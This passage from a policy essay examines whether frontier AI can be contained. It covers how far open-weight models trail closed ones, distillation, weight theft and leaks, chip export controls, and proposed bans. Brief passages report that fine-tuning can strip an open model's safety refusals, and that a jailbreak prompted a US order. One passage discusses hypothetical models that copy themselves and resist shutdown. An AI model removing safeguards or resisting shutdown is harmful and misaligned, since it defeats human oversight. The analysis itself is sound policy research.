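The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The two tests together gave a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

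The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-run company. But the institute did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. They were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

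Epoch AI measures general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months. This test favors open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5 percent of simulated resamplings of the scores. When Edwards and Emberson required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

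The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, including some it has never published. It uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate task difficulty and model ability together. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers. They judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The hacking result closely matched the British institute's.

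The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. A model can do better on a public test because its developers prepared it for the test or because the questions appeared in its training data. CAISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2. The model scored 91 percent on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, level with Claude Opus 4.8. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another computer language, it scored 42 percent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding.

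Judgements of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were even more contradictory. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluation company Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Earlier estimates had put China six to twelve months behind.

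A week later, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

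In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and only four publicly released closed models had ever completed it before. The best of those succeeded six or seven times in ten. Whether Kimi K3 had caught up with them depends on whether the comparison is of what a model can do at all or what it can do reliably. What a model can do at all matters more to an attacker who can make many attempts.

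| Measured by | What they tested | Open-weight models from | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson | The same index | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter test |
| CAISI | Its own mix of tests | April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | Its own mix of tests | June 2026 | About 6, from release dates |
| UK AISI | Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
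| UK AISI | Hacking | April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 |

The lag shrank over the two years to 2025, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and has shown no clear trend since. Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months to four, but the two figures may not be comparable, because one is an average over almost three years and the other over five months. UK AISI's hacking figure fell in 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Barry used a different index, so this doesn't prove that the lag grew either.

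All these figures compare models that the public can use, so they understate how far ahead the leading laboratories are. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased models in Kaplan's charts, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on public sale. Measuring the gap in months can also hide a growing difference in ability, because if progress speeds up, a model that stays six months behind falls further behind in what it can do.

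A lag of four to eight months is the best evidence for the fast-spread claim, especially since American controls on chip sales to China were in force throughout the period. But it does not show that hundreds of actors can each build a near-frontier model within months. A handful of well-funded companies, most of them Chinese, built such models and then chose to publish the weights. If they stopped publishing, everybody with less money would again have to wait as long as the formula implies. The spread to everyone else depends on those companies' decisions, which their governments could influence.

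### How much distillation explains

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued from scaling laws, the regular relationship between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance. China makes few advanced chips, so in his view it cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips. He thinks Chinese companies keep up because distillation partly makes up for the shortage.

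Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, have questioned how much of China's progress distillation explains. If it explains most of the progress, American companies could lengthen the lag by policing their accounts, but if Chinese teams mostly rely on their own skill, closing those accounts would gain little time.

The uneven results of Chinese models fit Amodei's account fairly well. A distilled model learns from its teacher's answers, and American companies block many requests for help with attacks, so such a model could do very well at ordinary coding and poorly at writing exploits, as Kimi K3 did. The Decoder also raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results. But a developer that lacked chips for long post-training, or that prepared its model for public benchmarks, could produce a model with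 the same profile. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to train the same model with and without the teacher's answers, and only the developers have the data to do that.

Other evidence suggests that distillation does not deserve most of the credit. GLM-5.2 nearly matched much stronger models at science and mathematics, but so did earlier Chinese models. DeepSeek also published detailed accounts of original methods that Western developers then adopted. And a developer needs a strong base model before distillation can add much, because a small or badly trained network cannot reproduce a good teacher model's reasoning. Distillation therefore probably saves Chinese developers who are already competent some months, and helps anyone else much less.

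Kaplan's disclosure complicates Amodei's argument about chips. If a frontier model can be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a Chinese company could probably assemble enough chips for one such run. It would have more trouble running as many experiments as Anthropic did to learn how to train so efficiently. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On that view, a chip shortage slows discovering new methods more than repeating known ones, and it should keep a rival behind, but not far behind.

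### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need the chips or experience required to train it. The stolen copy would probably fit on one or two hard drives, since the weights of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, defines five levels of security by the strongest attacker each would probably stop. The first level would stop amateurs, the second professional hackers, the third criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, and the fourth the routine operations of the most capable states. The fifth would stop those states even if they made the theft a top priority. RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies. Developers can therefore expect to protect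 their weights from most criminals long before they can protect them from a determined major power.

The known leaks of weights came from people who already had legitimate access. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of an older Mistral model that the customer was running on its own machines. Developers who keep every copy on their own servers avoid leaks by outside researchers and customers, though their own staff could still take a copy.

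As of December 2025, no theft of a closed frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed, which is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and a government that discovered a theft might keep quiet to protect its sources. American and British investigators did not expose Klaus Fuchs until more than four years after he passed on the atomic bomb design.

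Once a dangerous model exists, deleting its weights does not solve the problem because, as Barnett points out, the developer could not prove to a rival government that it had destroyed every copy. He therefore thinks governments should prevent the training of such models, since restricting their use afterwards would mean monitoring every small group of chips able to run them.

Spies who stole weights for a foreign government would have good reason to keep them secret, since they would give that government no advantage if everyone had them. The government would need its own chips to run the model for many users, and within months the developer would have a better model, which the spies would have to steal too.

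## Model weights after release: what can still be controlled

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of the conditions that made restraint feasible in the past get worse.

| Condition | Private weights | Published weights | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Yes, for training | Partly | Users still need chips, but far fewer |
| Visible breaches | Partly | No | Nobody outside can see what a private server is running |
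| Distinguishable uses | Partly | No | The same file can draft medical notes or malware |
| Cheap abstention | No | Partly | Users can give up one dangerous model if a safe one is nearly as good |
| Felt harm | Partly | Partly | Nothing |
| Know-how not in documents | Partly | No | The developer has already done the training |
| Stoppable leak | Partly | No | Anyone who wants a copy can have one |

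The closest historical case to released weights is strong encryption, which met none of the conditions and spread almost at once. Premise 3, that nobody can contain information, is therefore strongest for released weights. But the encryption program PGP ran on any personal computer, while the largest models need expensive machines.

### Why a release is final

Kimi K3, which Moonshot published on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the files take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one external drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, downloading them takes

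(1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) / 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds

or about three and a half hours. Every copy works as well as the original and can produce more copies. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, point out that someone who steals centrifuges, uranium ore or drugs cannot do this. Police who seize a stolen kilogram of uranium reduce the amount in criminal hands, but deleting one copy of a file achieves nothing if another survives.

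A government could not convincingly recall a model even before its release, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Barnett explains that training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and that developers save many intermediate versions. Someone might also extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. If a developer had shared the weights with only a few partners, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly verify that they had succeeded.

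Users can also remove a published model's safety features by fine-tuning it, as Özcan and colleagues note. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that this sometimes takes only minutes. He describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the refusals were gone, but not that a beginner could have followed the answer in a laboratory.

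### The LLaMA leak

The LLaMA files that leaked in March 2023 held four models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Meta had offered them only to researchers, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations that accepted a noncommercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. These requests work when a company hosts the file, but no company hosts a file shared over BitTorrent, because the people downloading it also supply it.

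Within weeks, volunteers had written software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. Stanford researchers showed that fine-tuning it into a helpful assistant cost less than $600. According to Fortune (2023), Meta said it would keep sharing its research.

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the danger of spam, fraud, malware and harassment. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Hawley's office, describes Meta's vetting as apparently minimal. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes the senators as writing that models like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors" after release.

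Nobody could undo the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, which is good evidence that release is permanent. But the leak is poor evidence of how much harm follows a release, because LLaMA was too weak to be very dangerous. There is no well-known case of a major attack that depended on the leaked files, and in July 2023 Meta itself published a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

### Chips, hosts and payments

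Anyone can store Kimi K3, but running it is harder. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, but these change from token to token, so a fast server has to hold all the weights in memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough memory, about 2.3 terabytes. Few individuals could buy one, but the chip-rental company Vast.ai advertises such servers by the hour in its own *Kimi K3*. A group willing to accept slower answers could instead link sixteen small desktop machines for a little over $100,000.

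This obstacle shrinks for any fixed level of ability, because algorithmic progress lets smaller models match older, larger ones. But the largest models have been growing. In July 2025, Kimi K2, which has one trillion weights, ran on two desktop Macs when compressed to four bits per weight (Willison, 2025). Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many weights and needs much more hardware.

Hardware therefore limits how much someone can do with a published model more than whether they can use it. One server may be enough to help design a virus or write an exploit, but running tens of thousands of agents at once, or reading a whole country's messages, takes a data centre. Restricting chips could hinder a government that wanted mass surveillance while doing little against a small terrorist group.

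Most businesses that use a large open model do so through a company that runs it for them. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that firms providing access are often best placed to act against misuse. But when a customer rents a bare server, the provider has little to monitor and may know only that the chips are busy. Moonshot also keeps some legal control over companies that host its Kimi K3 model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the model's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

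Governments can also pressure the sites that distribute the files. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey an American order. Moonshot's page for Kimi K3 also links to ModelScope, a Chinese site that would not have to.

Payment companies can effectively pressure a host that depends on them. In December 2020 Mastercard and Visa stopped processing payments on the pornography site Pornhub, and within days the site removed most of its videos, whose uploaders it had not verified. The same pressure could make a commercial host drop a dangerous model, but it would not affect people who share the file for free.

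Legal liability has a similar limit, since it mainly deters companies with money to lose. In September 2026, Sharma reported that the Trump administration was considering an order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, as well as trade restrictions on Moonshot. The limits on Chinese models that Congress had passed by then all applied to the government's own purchases. A defence bill of December 2025, for instance, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Sharma doubts a ban on downloads would be lawful. Vagle thinks any licensing system for weights should include protections for free speech, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech.

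### Old models and new releases

Developers cannot recall a published model, but it goes out of date. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, Moonshot reported 42 percent for Kimi K3 and 13 percent for GLM-5.2, released the month before. On graduate-level science questions the scores were 93.5 and 91.2, so the older model was nearly as good on work that both could already do.

Users who need the best available model therefore depend on the next release. Sharma compares this with telecoms equipment, where countries came to depend on the Chinese supplier Huawei. She argues that a country adopting a Chinese model keeps the weights for good but still has to return to the supplier for a better model.

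China could stop those releases. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. In a speech that month, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing but also for "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two. If China stopped the releases, everyone would keep Kimi K3, but further progress in open-weight models would depend on developers elsewhere.

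How much less dangerous a released model becomes over time depends on the type of danger. An old model becomes less useful to a hacker as software makers fix the flaws it can find, especially if they have newer models to help them. Nobody can patch human bodies in the same way, so a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus would stay about as dangerous as when it was released. It could even become more dangerous as its holders fine-tune it and give it better tools.

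### Banning dangerous models

In a July statement for Anthropic, Amodei objected that only people who obey the law would comply with a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that a ban would also shield American AI companies from competition and do nothing about the danger he fears most, an authoritarian government with the strongest models. That government might train them in secret and never publish them. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, opposed a ban under the heading "Regulate conduct, not code".

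MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also thinks that banning open models as a category is a terrible idea. He proposes instead that the government review the safety of all highly capable models, open or closed, and ban those that fail. He compares the objection that lawbreakers would ignore a ban to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and replies that many countries have banned guns and become safer. He argues that someone who wanted an outlawed model would need a site like Hugging Face to get it or a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it, and American law reaches all of them. The model would survive on the dark web, but ordinary companies and users would not look for it there.

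"Is the Spread of AI Inevitable?" overstates how much people need the companies that host models and rent out servers. LLaMA spread through BitTorrent, and a criminal group can buy its own server. Guns are also a poor comparison, because seizing a gun removes it from circulation, while other copies of a model can remain. Images of child abuse, which the paper also mentions, are a better comparison because they are files too. Large platforms find known images by comparing digital fingerprints. A simple fingerprint would catch exact copies of a banned model but miss a version that had been retrained even slightly, so hosts would need a looser test of resemblance.

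Still, bans on files do reduce casual use, as the closure of Megaupload did. Whether that is enough depends on who does the harm. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model, 900 of them casual and 100 determined, and a ban stops 90 percent of the casual users and 10 percent of the determined ones. If each determined user does five times as much harm as a casual one, total harm falls from 1,400 units to 540, a 61 percent drop. If each does 100 times as much, it falls from 10,900 to 9,090, only 17 percent. Harassment and petty fraud are probably closer to the first case. With an engineered pandemic, a determined user would do far more than 100 times the harm of a casual one. Amodei's objection is therefore strong for the catastrophes he worries about and much weaker for everyday abuse.

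How much disruption a ban causes depends on how many models it covers. Lawfare reports that Chinese open models had under 2 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024, and roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models there in 2026. Banning all of them would disrupt many businesses, but if a ban covered only one model that had failed its tests, users could usually switch to another.

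Amodei and MacCarthy differ on bans, but both want compulsory testing of the most capable models before release. It is harder to control a foreign developer that publishes a dangerous model without testing it. MacCarthy admits that American law cannot easily reach companies and servers abroad, and like Amodei he wants China to cooperate. He would also put pressure on foreign developers by making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling in the United States. This pressure may be the best argument for a ban, even though a ban cannot remove weights that are already public. A company like Moonshot, whose paid service has reportedly tripled its revenue since Kimi K3 appeared, would have a reason to test its next model before publishing it.

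### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett examines the feasibility of an arrangement close to the halt that his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours. Governments would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips and restrict research that would undermine the limit. People could keep using existing models.

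He identifies 15 pathways by which governments could lose this option, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Evasion of chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including greater use of computing power at inference | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | |
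| Dangerous models | Development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of models that can operate without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change, such as a war between the United States and China | Influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; lack of credible enforcement |

According to Barnett, eight of the other pathways can directly lead to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, which can then lead to its release. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, greatly help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

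His plan focuses on training because training is much easier to find. By his figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a few means eight, inspectors trying to control use would have to find installations about 1,000 to 12,000 times smaller. They would also have to detect forbidden work at those sites, such as designing a biological weapon, or confirm that the chips ran only approved models. If a model could do AI research, even modest use of it might produce better training methods, which would weaken the limit on training too.

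Models that could find their own computing power, copy themselves and resist being shut down would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers extreme responses, including disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet, and warns that even these might fail.

The comparison between training and running a model does not depend on Barnett's opinion of a halt, and Kimi K3 supports it. His ratings are less secure because they are judgements, and he admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to recognise a model that has become catastrophically dangerous. His conclusion that governments should act early is more persuasive to someone who already thinks that they may need to stop AI development. He also assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. That may not hold for long,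 because his definition includes models that substantially help to build dangerous ones, and Amodei says that AI increasingly helps to develop its successors.

Barnett's proposals for the present are more modest than a halt. He wants governments to keep chip production concentrated, require new chips to report their location and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These measures are mainly meant to make training easier to monitor. They would also make published models somewhat easier to control, because more of the people running them would depend on cloud companies that a government can regulate.

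## How restrictions on chips and models have worked so far

Governments have already restricted AI at several points between the chip factory and the user. Since 2022 the United States has limited chip sales to China, drafted limits on exporting model weights and briefly cut off access to two models. In October 2026 China proposed controls of its own. If the inevitability argument is right, the people these measures target should soon have got what they wanted anyway. People did get around some of the restrictions. Others ended because the government that imposed them changed its mind, which is not evidence that the technology was impossible to contain.

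### Chip controls on China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States could no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The controls were therefore meant to delay China, and they fail if Chinese developers catch up about as soon as they would have without them.

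The first version of the rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia cut the connection speed of its H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the H800. The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023, but Chinese companies kept the chips they had bought. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, published in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia meanwhile designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the new limit.

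Smugglers supplied China with chips that the rules did cover. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers don't report their sales. A single developer with 140,000 H100s could have done four training runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, some of them labeled with the name of an invented company.

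A Chinese company could also rent restricted chips abroad quite legally, because the rules covered the sale of hardware and not its use over the internet. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this route. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), Chinese companies now need a licence to use clusters in overseas data centres equivalent to about 750 H100s or more. An H100 performs roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations in a 90-day training run, so a cluster of that size manages

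750 × 3 × 10²¹ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴

which is about what the K2-Horizon team spent on pre-training its largest model. The limit is therefore strict for training, at roughly a fortieth of a 10²⁶ run. It is generous for inference, since a single server with eight newer chips can hold Kimi K3.

The first reports since then describe Chinese laboratories slowing down. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Z.ai had planned to launch GLM-5.5, with 3 trillion weights, in November, but released GLM-5.4, a quarter of that size, and may not finish GLM-5.5 until 2027. These reports name no sources, and they appeared one week after the rule took effect, too soon for it to have caused most of the delay. The News International attributes part of Z.ai's trouble to American companies' measures against distillation. Training a model that large is also difficult,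 and late launches are common in the industry. If Chinese releases are still arriving more slowly in mid-2027, that will be much better evidence that the rule is slowing them.

The longer-term evidence is mainly that, after four years of controls, the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, still trail the best closed models by four to eight months. If the controls made no difference and American developers had no other advantage, that gap should have closed. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. But those companies also had an earlier start and more money, and might have led anyway.

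By the formula for catching up, a developer limited to a tenth of the leaders' training budget should lag by roughly seven months to two years, depending on how fast algorithms improve. If the controls limited Chinese developers that much, their observed lag is at or below the low end of that range. They may have had more chips than legal sales imply, or imitation may have made up for part of the shortage. Either way, the controls have probably delayed them by months, and nobody has shown a delay of years.

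### Reversals on the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 as well, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly in unsold stock. In July the administration decided to allow the sales again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from them. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25 percent share. By the measure that the export rules use, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20.

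The ban on the H200 still had some effect, despite smuggling, when the United States allowed sales to China. The chip was better than any Chinese one, and Chinese buyers paid smugglers a premium for it. Allowing the sales was a political choice. Officials argued that Chinese developers should depend on American technology, and the reversals came during trade negotiations in which China could withhold rare earths.

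The Chinese government then discouraged its own laboratories from buying the H200, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* They see this as the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out sprint towards AGI, because a country whose first priority was having the best models would take the better chip. This counts against the simplest version of premise 2, that a rival will always go ahead as fast as it can. But the Chinese government may also have accepted weaker models now in order to have its own chip industry later, which would still be a way of racing.

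### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chips

Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the controls defeated their own purpose by pushing China to build a cheap, open and self-sufficient supply of AI and give it away. If they are right, a restriction can be worse than no restriction, even if it works for a while. In October 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Chinese chipmakers gained customers they would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia.

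It is hard to give the controls most of the credit for Chinese chips, however, because their development began before the controls. The Chinese government had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015. Huawei launched its first large AI training chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019, and SMIC was already making chips of the seven-nanometre generation by the summer of 2022, before the October rules.

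Limits on chip sales raise demand for Chinese substitutes, while limits on chip-making equipment make those substitutes harder to produce. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Analysts had expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20 chips in China in 2024, so Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia quickly. Investigators had also found that some of Huawei's earlier Ascend chips contained silicon that TSMC had made in Taiwan for a different Chinese company.

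The H200 episode was an unplanned test of whether the ban was the main reason China was replacing American chips with its own. If it was, lifting the ban should have brought customers back, but the Chinese government turned the chips away. Three years of restrictions may have convinced the government never to rely on American suppliers again, or it may have wanted its own industry all along. The evidence fits both explanations, and under either one, selling more chips would do little to stop China from building its own.

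### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a far more ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It aimed to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep rivals from getting the strongest American models. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries faced a cap on how many they could buy, and China, Russia and others under arms embargoes remained barred.

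The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models, as well as any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, since a foreign buyer could download something better. In effect, officials accepted premise 3 (that nobody can contain information) for published weights but not for private ones.

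An opponent using the inevitability argument would have predicted that the capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers and that open-weight models would soon match the controlled ones. Neither prediction was tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. It argued that the requirements would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. Six days later, the Chinese research institute 赛迪智库 published *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a translation of the rule for Chinese officials.

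Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the control on weights would have become less effective over time, since most of the Claude models of 2026 would have fallen below its threshold. But the fault was in the threshold officials chose, which they could have lowered.

Licensing continued after the Diffusion rule ended. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes the rule as largely defensive and Trump's second-term measures as more aggressive and transactional. It sees the United States moving towards a worldwide system in which a country may need White House approval to train its own frontier models. The administration also promotes exports of complete packages of American AI technology.

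### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. They returned on 1 July, after the department reversed the order.

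The order applied to many people who posed no danger. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories were born abroad, although some have since become citizens.

If the inevitability argument is right, users shut out of a model should soon find an equivalent elsewhere. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and a day after that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free of the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was coincidence. The order may explain the timing and the marketing, but it did not cause these models to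 be built, because nobody trains a large model that quickly. GLM-5.2 was also not an equal replacement, since it was about four months behind the frontier in hacking, the skill that worried the department.

The order stopped access almost perfectly. Once Anthropic had switched the models off, outside users had no way to restore them. But the order cut off everyone, including the American companies that use Fable 5 to find flaws in their own software. Officials may have relented because Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak or because of the disruption, but nobody had found a way around the order.

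Graylin and Rosenwasser make a stronger case about the lasting effect. Foreign customers learned that an American model could become unavailable overnight, and the American defence contractor Palantir publicly advised its customers to use open-weight models so that they would control their fate. If many follow that advice, the restriction will have moved users to models to which nobody can restrict access. Downloads alone cannot measure this shift, because low prices were already attracting users to Chinese open-weight models before June.

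### Distillation and Moonshot

The American campaign against distillation includes accusations by three US agencies in September and efforts by Anthropic and OpenAI to find and block suspicious accounts. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

On the inevitability argument, enough requests will get through whatever the companies do, because a distiller can always open new accounts. We cannot test this with the figure of 200 million, which includes only what Anthropic caught. The best evidence is an internal DeepSeek estimate reported by The News International. Researchers there reckoned that they were three to six months behind the best American models and could fall nine months behind if they lost access to distillation entirely. If so, distillation shortens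 a competent laboratory's lag by three to six months, and a complete block, which is unlikely, would at most triple the lag. The estimate is second-hand, but DeepSeek's researchers had little reason to exaggerate their dependence on distillation.

The trade restrictions that the Trump administration has threatened to impose on Moonshot have a precedent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, on its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to sell it technology. Seventeen months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then one of the strongest open-weight models in the world. A listing limits what a company can buy but doesn't directly affect what it can publish. The threat might matter more to Moonshot than the listing did to Z.ai if the restrictions also stopped Americans from paying for Moonshot's fast-growing service.

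### Evaded or withdrawn

Whether people got round a restriction and whether the government kept it are separate questions, and the American measures divide differently on each.

| Restriction | Did people get round it? | Did the government withdraw or loosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to China, since 2022 | Partly, through redesigned chips, smuggling and rented servers | Yes, for the H20 and H200 |
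| Remote use of chips, November 2026 | Too early to tell | No |
| AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Nobody yet had to comply | Yes, entirely |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No | Yes, after 19 days |
| Measures against distillation | Partly | No |

Only the chip controls and the measures against distillation provide evidence that the technology escapes whatever governments do, and in both cases the escape was partial and slow enough for the delay to matter. A defender of the inevitability argument could reply that the withdrawn restrictions also fit the pattern, because restrictions cost companies money, the companies lobby, and governments give way. American controls on encryption ended in much this way in 2000.

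That is a serious argument, but it is about politics, and political outcomes vary. Governments kept limits on CFCs and nuclear exports for decades, although both were expensive for some industries. The United States has kept its strongest chips off the Chinese market through two presidencies and has just extended the rule to rented chips. It dropped its broadest measures fastest, and those hurt American companies and friendly countries as well as China.

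### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export restrictions of its own, after having been the main example in the argument that restriction by one country is pointless. Its commerce and science ministries published the proposal as Announcement 48 (商务部, 2026). It would add 40 technologies to the list of those that China bans or restricts from export. Twenty-three concern AI, namely large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 are in biomedicine and solar power.

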